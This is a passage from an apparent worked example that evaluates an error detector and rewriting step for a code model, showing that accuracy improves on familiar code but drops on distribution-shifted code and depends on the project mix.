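| Errors corrected | 56 | 8 | 64 |
| Correct predictions spoiled | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Right after rewriting | 688 | 104 | 792 |
| Accuracy before | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| Accuracy after | 86% | 52% | 79.2% |

Overall accuracy rises by 3.2 points, but accuracy on shifted code falls by 8 points. The engineer chose the threshold on familiar code, where the detector flags 60% of errors and 5% of correct predictions. On shifted code, it flags half of the errors and half of the correct predictions, which is no better than choosing programs at random. The rewriting step also does worse there, correcting 20% of flagged errors and turning 40% of flagged correct predictions into errors. With 8 corrections and 24 new errors, McNemar's test gives a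 p-value of about 0.007, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

The overall result also depends on the mix of programs. If a share s of the programs is shifted, the change in accuracy is

6 × (1 − s) − 8 × s = 6 − 14s

percentage points. It is positive when s is 20%, as in the test, but becomes negative once s exceeds about 43%. A company that started using the tool on many new projects could therefore lose accuracy without any change to the model or the rewriting method. If the engineer rewrote only programs from familiar projects, the model would be right about 688 + 120 = 808 of the 1,000 programs, or 80.8%, which is better than rewriting flagged programs from every project.
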